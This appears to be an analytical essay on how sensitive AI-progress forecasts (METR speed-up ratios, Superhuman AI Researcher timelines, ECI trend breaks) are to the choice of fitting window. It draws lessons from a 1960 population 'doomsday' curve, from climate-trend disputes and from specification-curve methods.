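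METR's November report on Anthropic changed the forecasts again. METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. From these estimates, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than 4%.

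All the forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone comes after the Automated Coder and is reached when a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50%. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The group's methods for the Superhuman AI Researcher produced these dates.

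| What the method extends | Date |
|---|---|
| Recent progress in research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate) | July or September 2027 |
| Productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Increase in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

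Two of these results depend directly on the start of the record. For the speed-up per ECI point, the date is December if the staff surveys are accurate and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier.

The AI Futures Model's February date comes from keeping only simulations in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. When Lifland and colleagues also required a factor of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later. A single value doesn't determine the recent growth rate, which then depends on the model's assumptions. Matching both values required slower growth than in most simulations that matched only the November value.

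The group's estimate of current progress also depends on what it measures. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised that figure to about 75%. By November, the estimated speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true because the percentages average over many predictions, while the November comparison uses only one quantity.

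### Forecasts of less than a year

METR's report also prompted shorter forecasts. Mowshowitz wrote that, on a naive extrapolation, AI systems may be less than a year from full recursive self-improvement, in which they build better AI systems with little human help. Ajeya Cotra of METR said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Both described the extrapolation as naive, and a simple feedback model shows how much it assumes.

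Suppose that the pace of progress, v, doubles with every fixed amount of progress. A faster pace then brings the next doubling sooner, and 1/v falls in a straight line until it reaches zero, where the pace is infinite. If the pace rises by a factor r over a period of length L, the time left at the end of that period is

L / (r − 1).

With METR's ratio of 1.9 and a period of one year, the pace becomes infinite 1.1 years after October 2026. At the ends of METR's confidence interval, the time is two years for a ratio of 1.5 and about seven months for a ratio of 2.8. At the ends of METR's broader range of plausible values, it is 3.3 years for a ratio of 1.3 and six months for a ratio of 3.

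The formula also depends on when the acceleration began. If the pace was normal until April 2026 and the whole increase happened in the next six months, the remaining time would be half as long. METR's ratio is an average over the whole year, so it does not show when the pace increased. If the pace jumped in late 2025 and has been constant since, the same ratio of 1.9 is not evidence of feedback.

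Benjamin Todd used a different series, Anthropic's data on how much of its AI research Claude does. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he extrapolated that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that the research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. According to Anthropic's September figures, Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August.

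Those two values are compatible with very different dates. If the share keeps growing by about 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 50% in February 2027 and 90% around the end of that year. If it follows an S-curve that starts at 1% in February 2026, it reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% in early 2027. Todd's dates are later than the S-curve's, so he has not chosen the fastest interpretation, but the series is too short to rule out either curve. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, and humans still supervise the work that Claude leads.

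Todd has some grounds for distrusting cautious extrapolations. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most had been too slow, including his own figures for what a continuing trend would bring by the end of 2026. But those 18 months included much of the recent speed-up, so the result does not show that faster forecasts usually do better.

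Mowshowitz became slightly more cautious than the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He warns that small changes in acceleration can move the predicted dates dramatically, and asks people who had changed their forecasts whether they were really so sensitive to the exact points on the AECI graph.

### What AI does at work

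In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Ramez Naam argues that the benchmark curves overstate both the current level and the growth rate. He compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how often AI succeeds at tasks inside the companies. The models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

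The horizons he estimated from ECI scores were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. METR had expected some gap, because experts who know a field can finish a task much faster than the skilled professionals who timed METR's tasks, but that difference was supposed to be at most about tenfold.

A gap of constant size would delay takeoff without changing the growth rate. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, which would add 1.8 years at 130.8 days per doubling. Growing from a horizon of 16 minutes to one of 167 hours would take 9.3 doublings, or 3.3 years. The calculation from 12 hours gives 497 days (1.4 years), although part of the difference arises because Naam uses an 80% success rate rather than 50%.

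Naam also makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's workplace horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the original AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's trend predicts. If he is right, a forecaster should replace both the starting level and the doubling time.

That claim rests on four months of data from one company, a shorter window than any of METR's. OpenAI changed its method between its September and November publications, and Google's data cover only one period, so they can't show a growth rate. Workers may also give AI harder tasks as it improves, which could keep the success rate at a given task length flat even as the models become more capable. Naam's adjustment for impossible requests removes only part of this problem. His evidence is therefore stronger against the benchmark's current level than against its growth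 rate.

Naam had earlier questioned whether AI contributes enough to research to keep progress accelerating. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated in September that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

One simple way to interpret this is to let g be the extra progress that AI returns for each unit of progress. The returns produce further returns, and the total is

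1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

as long as g is below 1. At 1, each gain leads to another of the same size and the process sustains itself. If feedback needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger, g is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI makes total progress 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. The November estimate of 1.7 times implies a g of 0.41, which would need to be 2.4 times stronger.

The two estimates differ on the size of the feedback, but neither puts it above the threshold today. Naam made his estimate nearly six weeks before METR published its report. What happens next depends on whether g rises as AI takes over more research or falls as good ideas become harder to find. In his November essay, Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. The company would have to keep increasing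 those inputs to maintain that part of the speed-up.

### A population forecast for 13 November 2026

An older forecast shows how long a curve with an infinite end can look right after its central assumption has failed. In *Doomsday*, an article in the journal *Science* in 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years:

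N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the calendar year. The population becomes infinite on 13 November 2026. With an exponent so close to 1, each doubling takes about half as long as the last, so q is about 50%. The feedback model behind the "less than a year" calculation has nearly the same shape.

| Year | Curve, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
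| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The population's growth rate peaked in the 1960s, at a little over 2% a year, while the curve required it to keep rising. The curve's growth rate overtook the actual one in the mid-1970s, but the population stayed above the curve for more than three decades, until the mid-1990s. Someone who compared the population with the curve in 1970 could have concluded that growth was ahead of schedule, even though its rate had already peaked.

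A demographer who tracked the growth rate would therefore have seen the failure about 20 years before one who tracked the total. A longer fitting window would not have helped, because the fall in birth rates that ended the acceleration came after the last data point. The world had about 8.3 billion people on 13 November 2026.

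## Reporting practices that show how much the window matters

Readers can't tell from a speed-up ratio or takeoff date alone how much it depends on the fitting window, but a few extra numbers can show them. Climate scientists have the most experience with these numbers, because their records are also noisy and several of their disputes have depended on the choice of starting year.

### Warming since 1998 and sea level since 1930

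The Fifth Assessment Report (2013) of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, addressed claims that global warming had stopped in 1998. The warming trend from 1998 to 2012 was less than half the trend since 1951. But 1998 began with a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperatures for about a year, so a trend line starting that year starts high. The IPCC therefore also printed the trends for three neighbouring periods.

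| Period | Warming, °C per decade | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2009 | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| 1996–2010 | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.24 |
| 1997–2011 | 0.07 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| 1998–2012 | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 |
| 1951–2012 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.14 |

An IPCC footnote compares warming trends over four short periods. Moving the start from 1996 to 1998 cuts the trend by almost two-thirds, though the end also moves, from a warm year to a cooler one. The uncertainty intervals for all four periods include the long-run trend of 0.12, so none of them is good evidence of a slowdown.

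A similar dispute arose over sea level in 2011. James Houston and Robert Dean fitted quadratics to 57 US tide gauges with records of 60 to 156 years and found a small average deceleration. They also found a deceleration in a reconstruction of global sea level from 1930 to 2007. Stefan Rahmstorf and Martin Vermeer replied by calculating the acceleration of global sea level for a range of starting years. It was positive for most of them, and starting in 1930 gave close to the lowest value. They argued that sea level had risen quickly around 1930 and more slowly in the middle of the century, so a quadratic, which assumes constant acceleration, described the period poorly. Houston and Dean defended their starting date in a published reply.

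Their global window covered 77 years. Haigh and colleagues later found that for windows shorter than about 90 years, the sign of the estimate depends on the starting date. A plot of the estimate against the starting year would have shown readers this without anyone having to judge why the researchers chose 1930.

### Has warming sped up?

After several record-hot years, people debated whether global warming was accelerating. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, tested four records of global surface temperature through 2023, three starting in 1850 and one in 1880. They fitted piecewise lines, searched for dates when the slope changed, and adjusted their significance tests for having searched across possible dates. Their model also let part of each year's deviation from the trend carry over into the next year.

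The version with connected segments gave one change in each record, between 1967 and 1973, and none after that. Treating the years as independent, with no carry-over between them, the same method gave further changes in 2000 and 2012 in one of the records. The leftover errors in that fit were strongly correlated, so the assumption of independence was wrong and the extra changes were probably false.

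Beaulieu and colleagues also calculated how large a speed-up would have to be for their test to detect it. In one record, the strongest candidate was 2012, when the fitted rate rose from 0.019 to 0.029 °C a year. With only 11 years of later data, the rate would have had to reach 0.039 °C a year, more than double the old one, to be detected. A real increase about half that size could go undetected. In Lancaster University's *Global warming is happening, but not statistically ‘surging,’ new study finds*, Rebecca Killick, one of the researchers, describes this threshold as a benchmark for other scientists.

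In March 2026, Grant Foster and Rahmstorf published the opposite conclusion. They estimated the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun's output, and subtracted them from temperatures up to 2024. Using three tests, they then found a significant acceleration. In *How robust is our accelerometer?*, Lenssen (2026) considers the methods generally sound but notes that the tests do not account for uncertainty in the subtraction, which leaves some natural variation in the data. Without the subtraction, the acceleration is not detectable.

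The two findings are compatible. The smallest detectable change in slope is proportional to the scatter around the trend, so removing half the scatter makes a change half as large detectable. Beaulieu and colleagues had written that accounting for El Niño would allow earlier detection. It is still uncertain how much of the recent warming comes from natural variability that the subtraction missed. Robert Lund, another of the 2024 researchers, was still unsure about an acceleration after the new result, according to Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*.

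AI researchers would find it harder to make the kind of adjustment Foster and Rahmstorf made. El Niño can be tracked through conditions in the Pacific, and eruptions and sunlight have their own records. But analysts who give reasoning models a separate trend line do so largely because the scores jumped, and an adjustment based on the scores themselves can make a trend look cleaner than it is.

Many reports said that Foster and Rahmstorf had predicted 1.5°C of warming by 2030. Foster corrected this in a comment under Lenssen's article, writing that they had only said what would happen if the pace of the last decade continued, and had not tried to find out why that decade had warmed so fast. Forecasts that extend METR's time horizons also need to distinguish between predicting what will happen and calculating what would happen if the trend continued.

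### A table of every reasonable fit

Rahmstorf and Vermeer varied only the starting year, but psychologists have developed two ways to vary many choices at once. In a multiverse analysis, which Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016, researchers list every defensible way of preparing the data and report the result for each combination. In a specification-curve analysis, Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson also sort the estimates by size and show which choices produced each one. They then test the whole set by estimating how often data with no effect would produce an equally strong set. When they applied the method to a claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people, only a few dozen of 1,728 reasonable analyses produced a significant effect.

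The same approach works for a speed-up ratio. The next table fits two connected segments to Epoch AI's published ECI scores up to December 2025, as Epoch does, but uses four starting dates and three breakpoints. The starting dates are the beginning of Epoch's extended data, the start of its April 2026 study, its usual cutoff and the release of GPT-4. The breakpoints are the turn of the year, the best-fitting date and the release of the first reasoning models.

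| Fit starts in | Break on 1 January 2024 | Break on 8 April 2024 | Break on 12 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 1.93 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| March 2022 | 5.56 | 3.60 | 2.85 |
| January 2023 | 1.75 | 1.51 | 1.31 |
| March 2023 | no ratio | 6.10 | 2.39 |

One cell has no meaningful ratio because the fitted slope before the break is negative. The ratios in all the other cells are above 1, so these choices don't affect the direction of the change, but they heavily affect its size. Nearly all the variation is again in the rate before the break, which ranges from −1.7 to 12.4 points a year, while the rate after it ranges from 15 to 18. A ratio exaggerates such differences when the earlier rate is close to zero, so it is worth publishing both slopes alongside it.

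A table like this can show that an estimate holds for only one window or breakpoint, but not that all the cells share an error. All 12 fits use the same index and the same 13 models from GPT-4 onwards, and assume two straight segments that meet. If the spacing of the index is wrong, every cell is wrong in the same direction. METR's doubling times for three starting years are a smaller version of such a table, with the same limitation.

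### Leaving out one model, or the most recent ones

Another check is to remove each model in turn, reselect the record models, and refit. The reselection is necessary because removing one record model can turn weaker models into records. Without GPT-3.5, for example, the older models Chinchilla and PaLM both become records. With the breakpoint fixed at 8 April 2024, the 17 refits give ratios between 1.70 (without Gemini 3 Pro) and 2.13 (without Gopher).

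No single score is therefore responsible for the speed-up, but the check doesn't test the influence of groups of models. If one of the four oldest models is removed, the other three preserve the early slope, and only a later starting date shows how much the speed-up depends on all four. The same problem arises if one developer's models share an error. Removing whole developers, years or model families in turn would catch some of these cases.

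Analysts can also refit the curve as it would have looked at earlier dates. In the next table, the window always starts in December 2021 and the breakpoint stays at 8 April 2024.

| Last record model in the fit | Points a year after the break | Speed-up ratio |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (17 December 2024) | 19.1 | 2.39 |
| o3 (16 April 2025) | 16.8 | 2.06 |
| GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 16.4 | 2.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) | 15.5 | 1.85 |

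The estimate falls every time. At the end of 2024 it would have been a speed-up of 2.4 times, largely because the record then ended just after reasoning models arrived. The fall does not mean that progress slowed in 2025, because a ratio produced by a jump shrinks as the record grows, as in the example based on Anthropic's growth rate.

Refitting at past dates catches estimates that depend on a favourable endpoint, but the check can be too lenient if it uses information from after those dates. Nobody in December 2024 could have known that April would be the best breakpoint, so a strict version would repeat the search at each date. The table also uses scores that Epoch AI calculated a year later with more benchmark results. Economists avoid this problem by storing old editions of their statistics. In 2001, Dean Croushore and Tom Stark published a collection of US economic data as they stood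 at each past date, so that others could test a forecast on the numbers its author would have had.

### A seven-month window set by a rule

An analyst who fixes the window before seeing the results cannot pick the one that gives the most striking answer. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how this can work and how much it leaves unresolved. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for AI models from February 2024 to August 2026 to measure how fast prices had fallen for a given level of capability.

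The method is a regression of the form

log price = α + β × capability + month effect + error.

The capability measure combines 64 benchmarks, much as the ECI does. The month effects measure how prices change at constant capability. Because the value of extra capability also changes over time, Zhu repeated the regression in a moving window of several months, took only the latest monthly change from each window, and chained these changes into an index. A window of k months requires k − 1 months of data before it gives its first change, so longer windows produce a shorter index.

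Zhu calculated the index for the price per token, a small piece of text, and for the price of a finished task, which is the token price multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. AI companies charge by the token, but customers care about the price of the task. Reasoning models use many more tokens, so the two prices can move in opposite directions. The data on tokens per task cover only 17 months, and a long window would take up most of that period.

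Zhu had stated in advance that the window would be the longest one for which the two indices share at least 12 monthly values. This rule gave a window of seven months instead of 13. Rates in the table are in log points a year, so −0.51 is a fall of about 40% and +0.47 a rise of about 60%.

| Window | Price per token | Price per task | Task rate minus token rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | −0.51 | +0.47 | +0.98 |
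| 13 months | −0.73 | −0.92 | −0.19 |

With the seven-month window, tasks became more expensive while tokens became cheaper. With the 13-month window, the price of a task fell faster than the price of a token. Zhu reported the second result but did not treat it as evidence, because it was based on only five monthly changes. The two 13-month rates also cover different periods, since the token index starts in January 2025 and the task index in March 2026.

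Even at seven months, the 95% interval for the task price ran from −0.45 to +1.39, so it could have been falling. Zhu therefore claimed only that the two rates differed. The interval for that gap ran from 0.02 to 1.95, and just excluded zero. The gap is no more precise than the task rate, but it is twice as large. Two simpler ways of calculating the interval included zero, and Zhu calls the size of the gap imprecise. (The abstract is less careful and states that the price per task stopped falling.)

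The rule prevented Zhu from choosing between the windows by their results, but it could not establish that seven months was the right length. Readers can see that the answer might depend on the window's length only from the printed 13-month result. A pre-stated window works best with a table of results for alternative windows.

A later version of the study shows how hard such rules are to keep. For the main index, which uses the token price and a 13-month window, Zhu moved the last month from August to July 2026, which shrank the yearly fall from 0.73 to 0.51 log points. Zhu had a good reason: the August prices came from live web pages and the earlier ones from archived copies, and only 9 of July's 295 price listings reappeared in August. But under a test Zhu had fixed beforehand, August should have stayed, and Zhu made the change after looking at the data. Zhu discloses all this in the later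 version and reports the result with August included, so readers can judge the decision. The later version also lists 15 variants that Zhu had registered in advance, with results ranging from a yearly fall of 0.89 to a rise of 0.10.

### Later data and old editions

Data that arrive after an analyst has chosen a curve are a stricter test of it, because the analyst can't have fitted the curve to them. Expanding-window validation imitates this with existing data. Beaulieu and colleagues similarly fitted their model to temperatures up to 2022 and used it to predict 2023. The actual 2023 temperature was above the 95% prediction interval in all four records.

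The full analysis, which included 2023, found no change in the trend, so that result does not prove an acceleration. A single surprising value, such as Claude Mythos Preview's in April 2026, can be the start of a faster trend or a one-off. Testing on later data catches curves that fit the past too closely, but it needs several new points to show that a growth rate has changed.

For any of these checks, readers need to know which version of the scores the analyst used. Epoch AI published a correction to its breakpoint analysis after someone pointed out a better way to join the two segments. The correction changed the slopes by about 0.1 points a year and moved the breakpoint by one day. Epoch AI described both methods, so readers can see why the two versions of the result differ.

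Changes to the scores themselves are harder to follow. When Epoch AI extended the index back to 2021, it checked that the models' order had hardly changed. Claude 3 Haiku moved the most, from 97th place to 102nd. This supports the ranking, but a growth rate depends on the distances between scores. Zhu removed six benchmarks that might have leaked into training data and found that the new capability scores ranked the models almost exactly as before, with a correlation of 0.998. But the estimated yearly fall in prices shrank by 0.49 log points, about two-thirds of the original estimate. In the later version, the effect is about 0.17 or 0.51, depending on how the regression treats errors in the capability scores.

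An index's developer should keep every edition available and recalculate the main growth rates from each. Comparing the results still won't reveal an error that has been in the index from the start, because every edition contains it.

### Missed changes, crowded tables and overlapping windows

A window fixed in advance can hide a real change. If growth doubled six months ago, a three-year average will barely show it. Analysts usually respond by looking at a recent window as well, but a short window produces many false alarms. Publishing the smallest change detectable in the data, as Beaulieu and colleagues did, is more useful. They estimated that a speed-up in warming that began in 2010 would have to be at least 84% to be detectable with data to 2024, 58% with data to 2030 and 39% with data to 2040.

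A similar calculation is possible for the ECI. Suppose that 19 record models have followed a trend of 15.5 points a year, that new ones arrive seven times a year, and that they scatter around the trend by 1.6 points. If the growth rate changes on a known date, the change has to be at least this large to be significant at the 5% level:

| New record models since the change | Time | Smallest significant change |
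|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3–4 months | 76% |
| 4 | 7 months | 36% |
| 7 | 1 year | 20% |

These thresholds would be higher if the analyst searched for the date or if models shared errors. A fixed window is less limiting than it seems, because in the first few months the data could not establish even a 50% speed-up, however the analyst chose the window. An analyst who sees signs of a speed-up can still report them, provided the report makes clear that the idea came from the same data.

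Conversely, a long table of windows can obscure a clear result. Anyone who dislikes a finding can add weak specifications until the range looks too wide to be useful. In the ECI table, the ratios run from 1.31 to 6.10, and one cell has no ratio. Two data-quality rules would narrow the range to 1.85 to 3.60. One requires at least three models before the breakpoint. The other excludes windows whose first "record" is below an earlier model's score, which removes the row for January 2023. These rules are sensible, but they were chosen here after the results were known, when it is easy to think of reasons for removing inconvenient cells. An analyst should write the rules down before seeing the results and present one main estimate, using the table to test it.

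The 11 ratios above 1 also don't count as 11 separate confirmations, because they share most of their data. An unusually low score for Claude 3 Opus would raise many of them together. The joint test from specification-curve analysis accounts for this overlap. For the ECI, an analyst would simulate steady growth with the real release dates, recalculate every ratio in the table for each simulation, and count how often the typical ratio was at least as high as the real one.

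For two windows, a formula is enough. Suppose one window lies inside another, growth is steady and the errors are independent and equally large. The difference between the two fitted slopes then has the variance

Var(short − long) = Var(short) − Var(long).

The variances subtract because least squares already makes the best use of all the data in the long window, so the error in the long-window slope is uncorrelated with the difference between the two slopes. With quarterly scores that scatter by 2 points, the slope has a standard error of 1.03 points a year over two years and 0.40 over four. The standard error of their difference is √(1.03² − 0.40²) = 0.95. Chance could therefore easily make the last two years appear to grow 1.5 points a year faster than all four.

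### A filled-in model report

The table shows these practices applied to Epoch AI's estimate for the ECI. The ranges marked with an asterisk are calculated from Epoch AI's published scores and were not reported by Epoch AI itself.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The best ECI score has risen 1.85 times as fast since April 2024 as before |
| Scale | ECI points a year, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 |
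| Data version | Extended edition with 149 models up to December 2025, after the correction; 17 record models |
| Window and reason | December 2021 to December 2025. Going back further would have added only two models, from 2019 and 2020, with a gap after them |
| Slopes | 8.3 points a year before the break, 15.5 after it |
| Breakpoint | 8 April 2024, the best of 5,000 candidate dates; 90% range March 2023 to August 2024 |
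| Interval for the ratio | 1.3 to 3.1 (90%, from resampling the models) |
| Other windows and breakpoints* | 1.3 to 6.1 in 11 of 12 combinations; no meaningful ratio in the other |
| One model removed* | 1.7 to 2.1 |
| Last two record models removed* | 2.0 if the window ends before them; 1.7 if it still runs to December 2025 |
| Prediction* | A line through the record models of 2027 will rise by more than 11.9 points a year |

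The entry for the last two record models, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, has two values because there are two ways to remove them. Ending the window in August 2025 also removes every other later model, and the ratio rises. Deleting only these two makes GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash records with slightly lower scores, and the ratio falls. Reporting only one value could make the estimate look too low or too high.

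The prediction also needs rules specific enough to prevent disputes later. It covers models released in 2027 and uses the edition of the index available on 31 January 2028. The threshold of 11.9 is halfway between the two slopes, and the analyst would recalculate it if that edition changed either slope. If fewer than four models set a record in 2027, the analyst would use the year's total gain instead of the fitted slope. With seven evenly spaced records that scatter by 1.6 points, the slope would have a standard error of about 1.8 points a year. The test would then give the wrong result about 2% of the time, whether growth followed the new rate or the old one.

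A slope below 11.9 would show that the faster growth had not lasted, but a slope above it would leave the size of the speed-up open. This is because steady growth of 15.7 points a year with a pause in 2023 also fits the scores and leads to almost the same prediction for 2027. Deciding between the two explanations would require measuring the models from before GPT-4 more precisely, for example by running those that still exist on more benchmarks.
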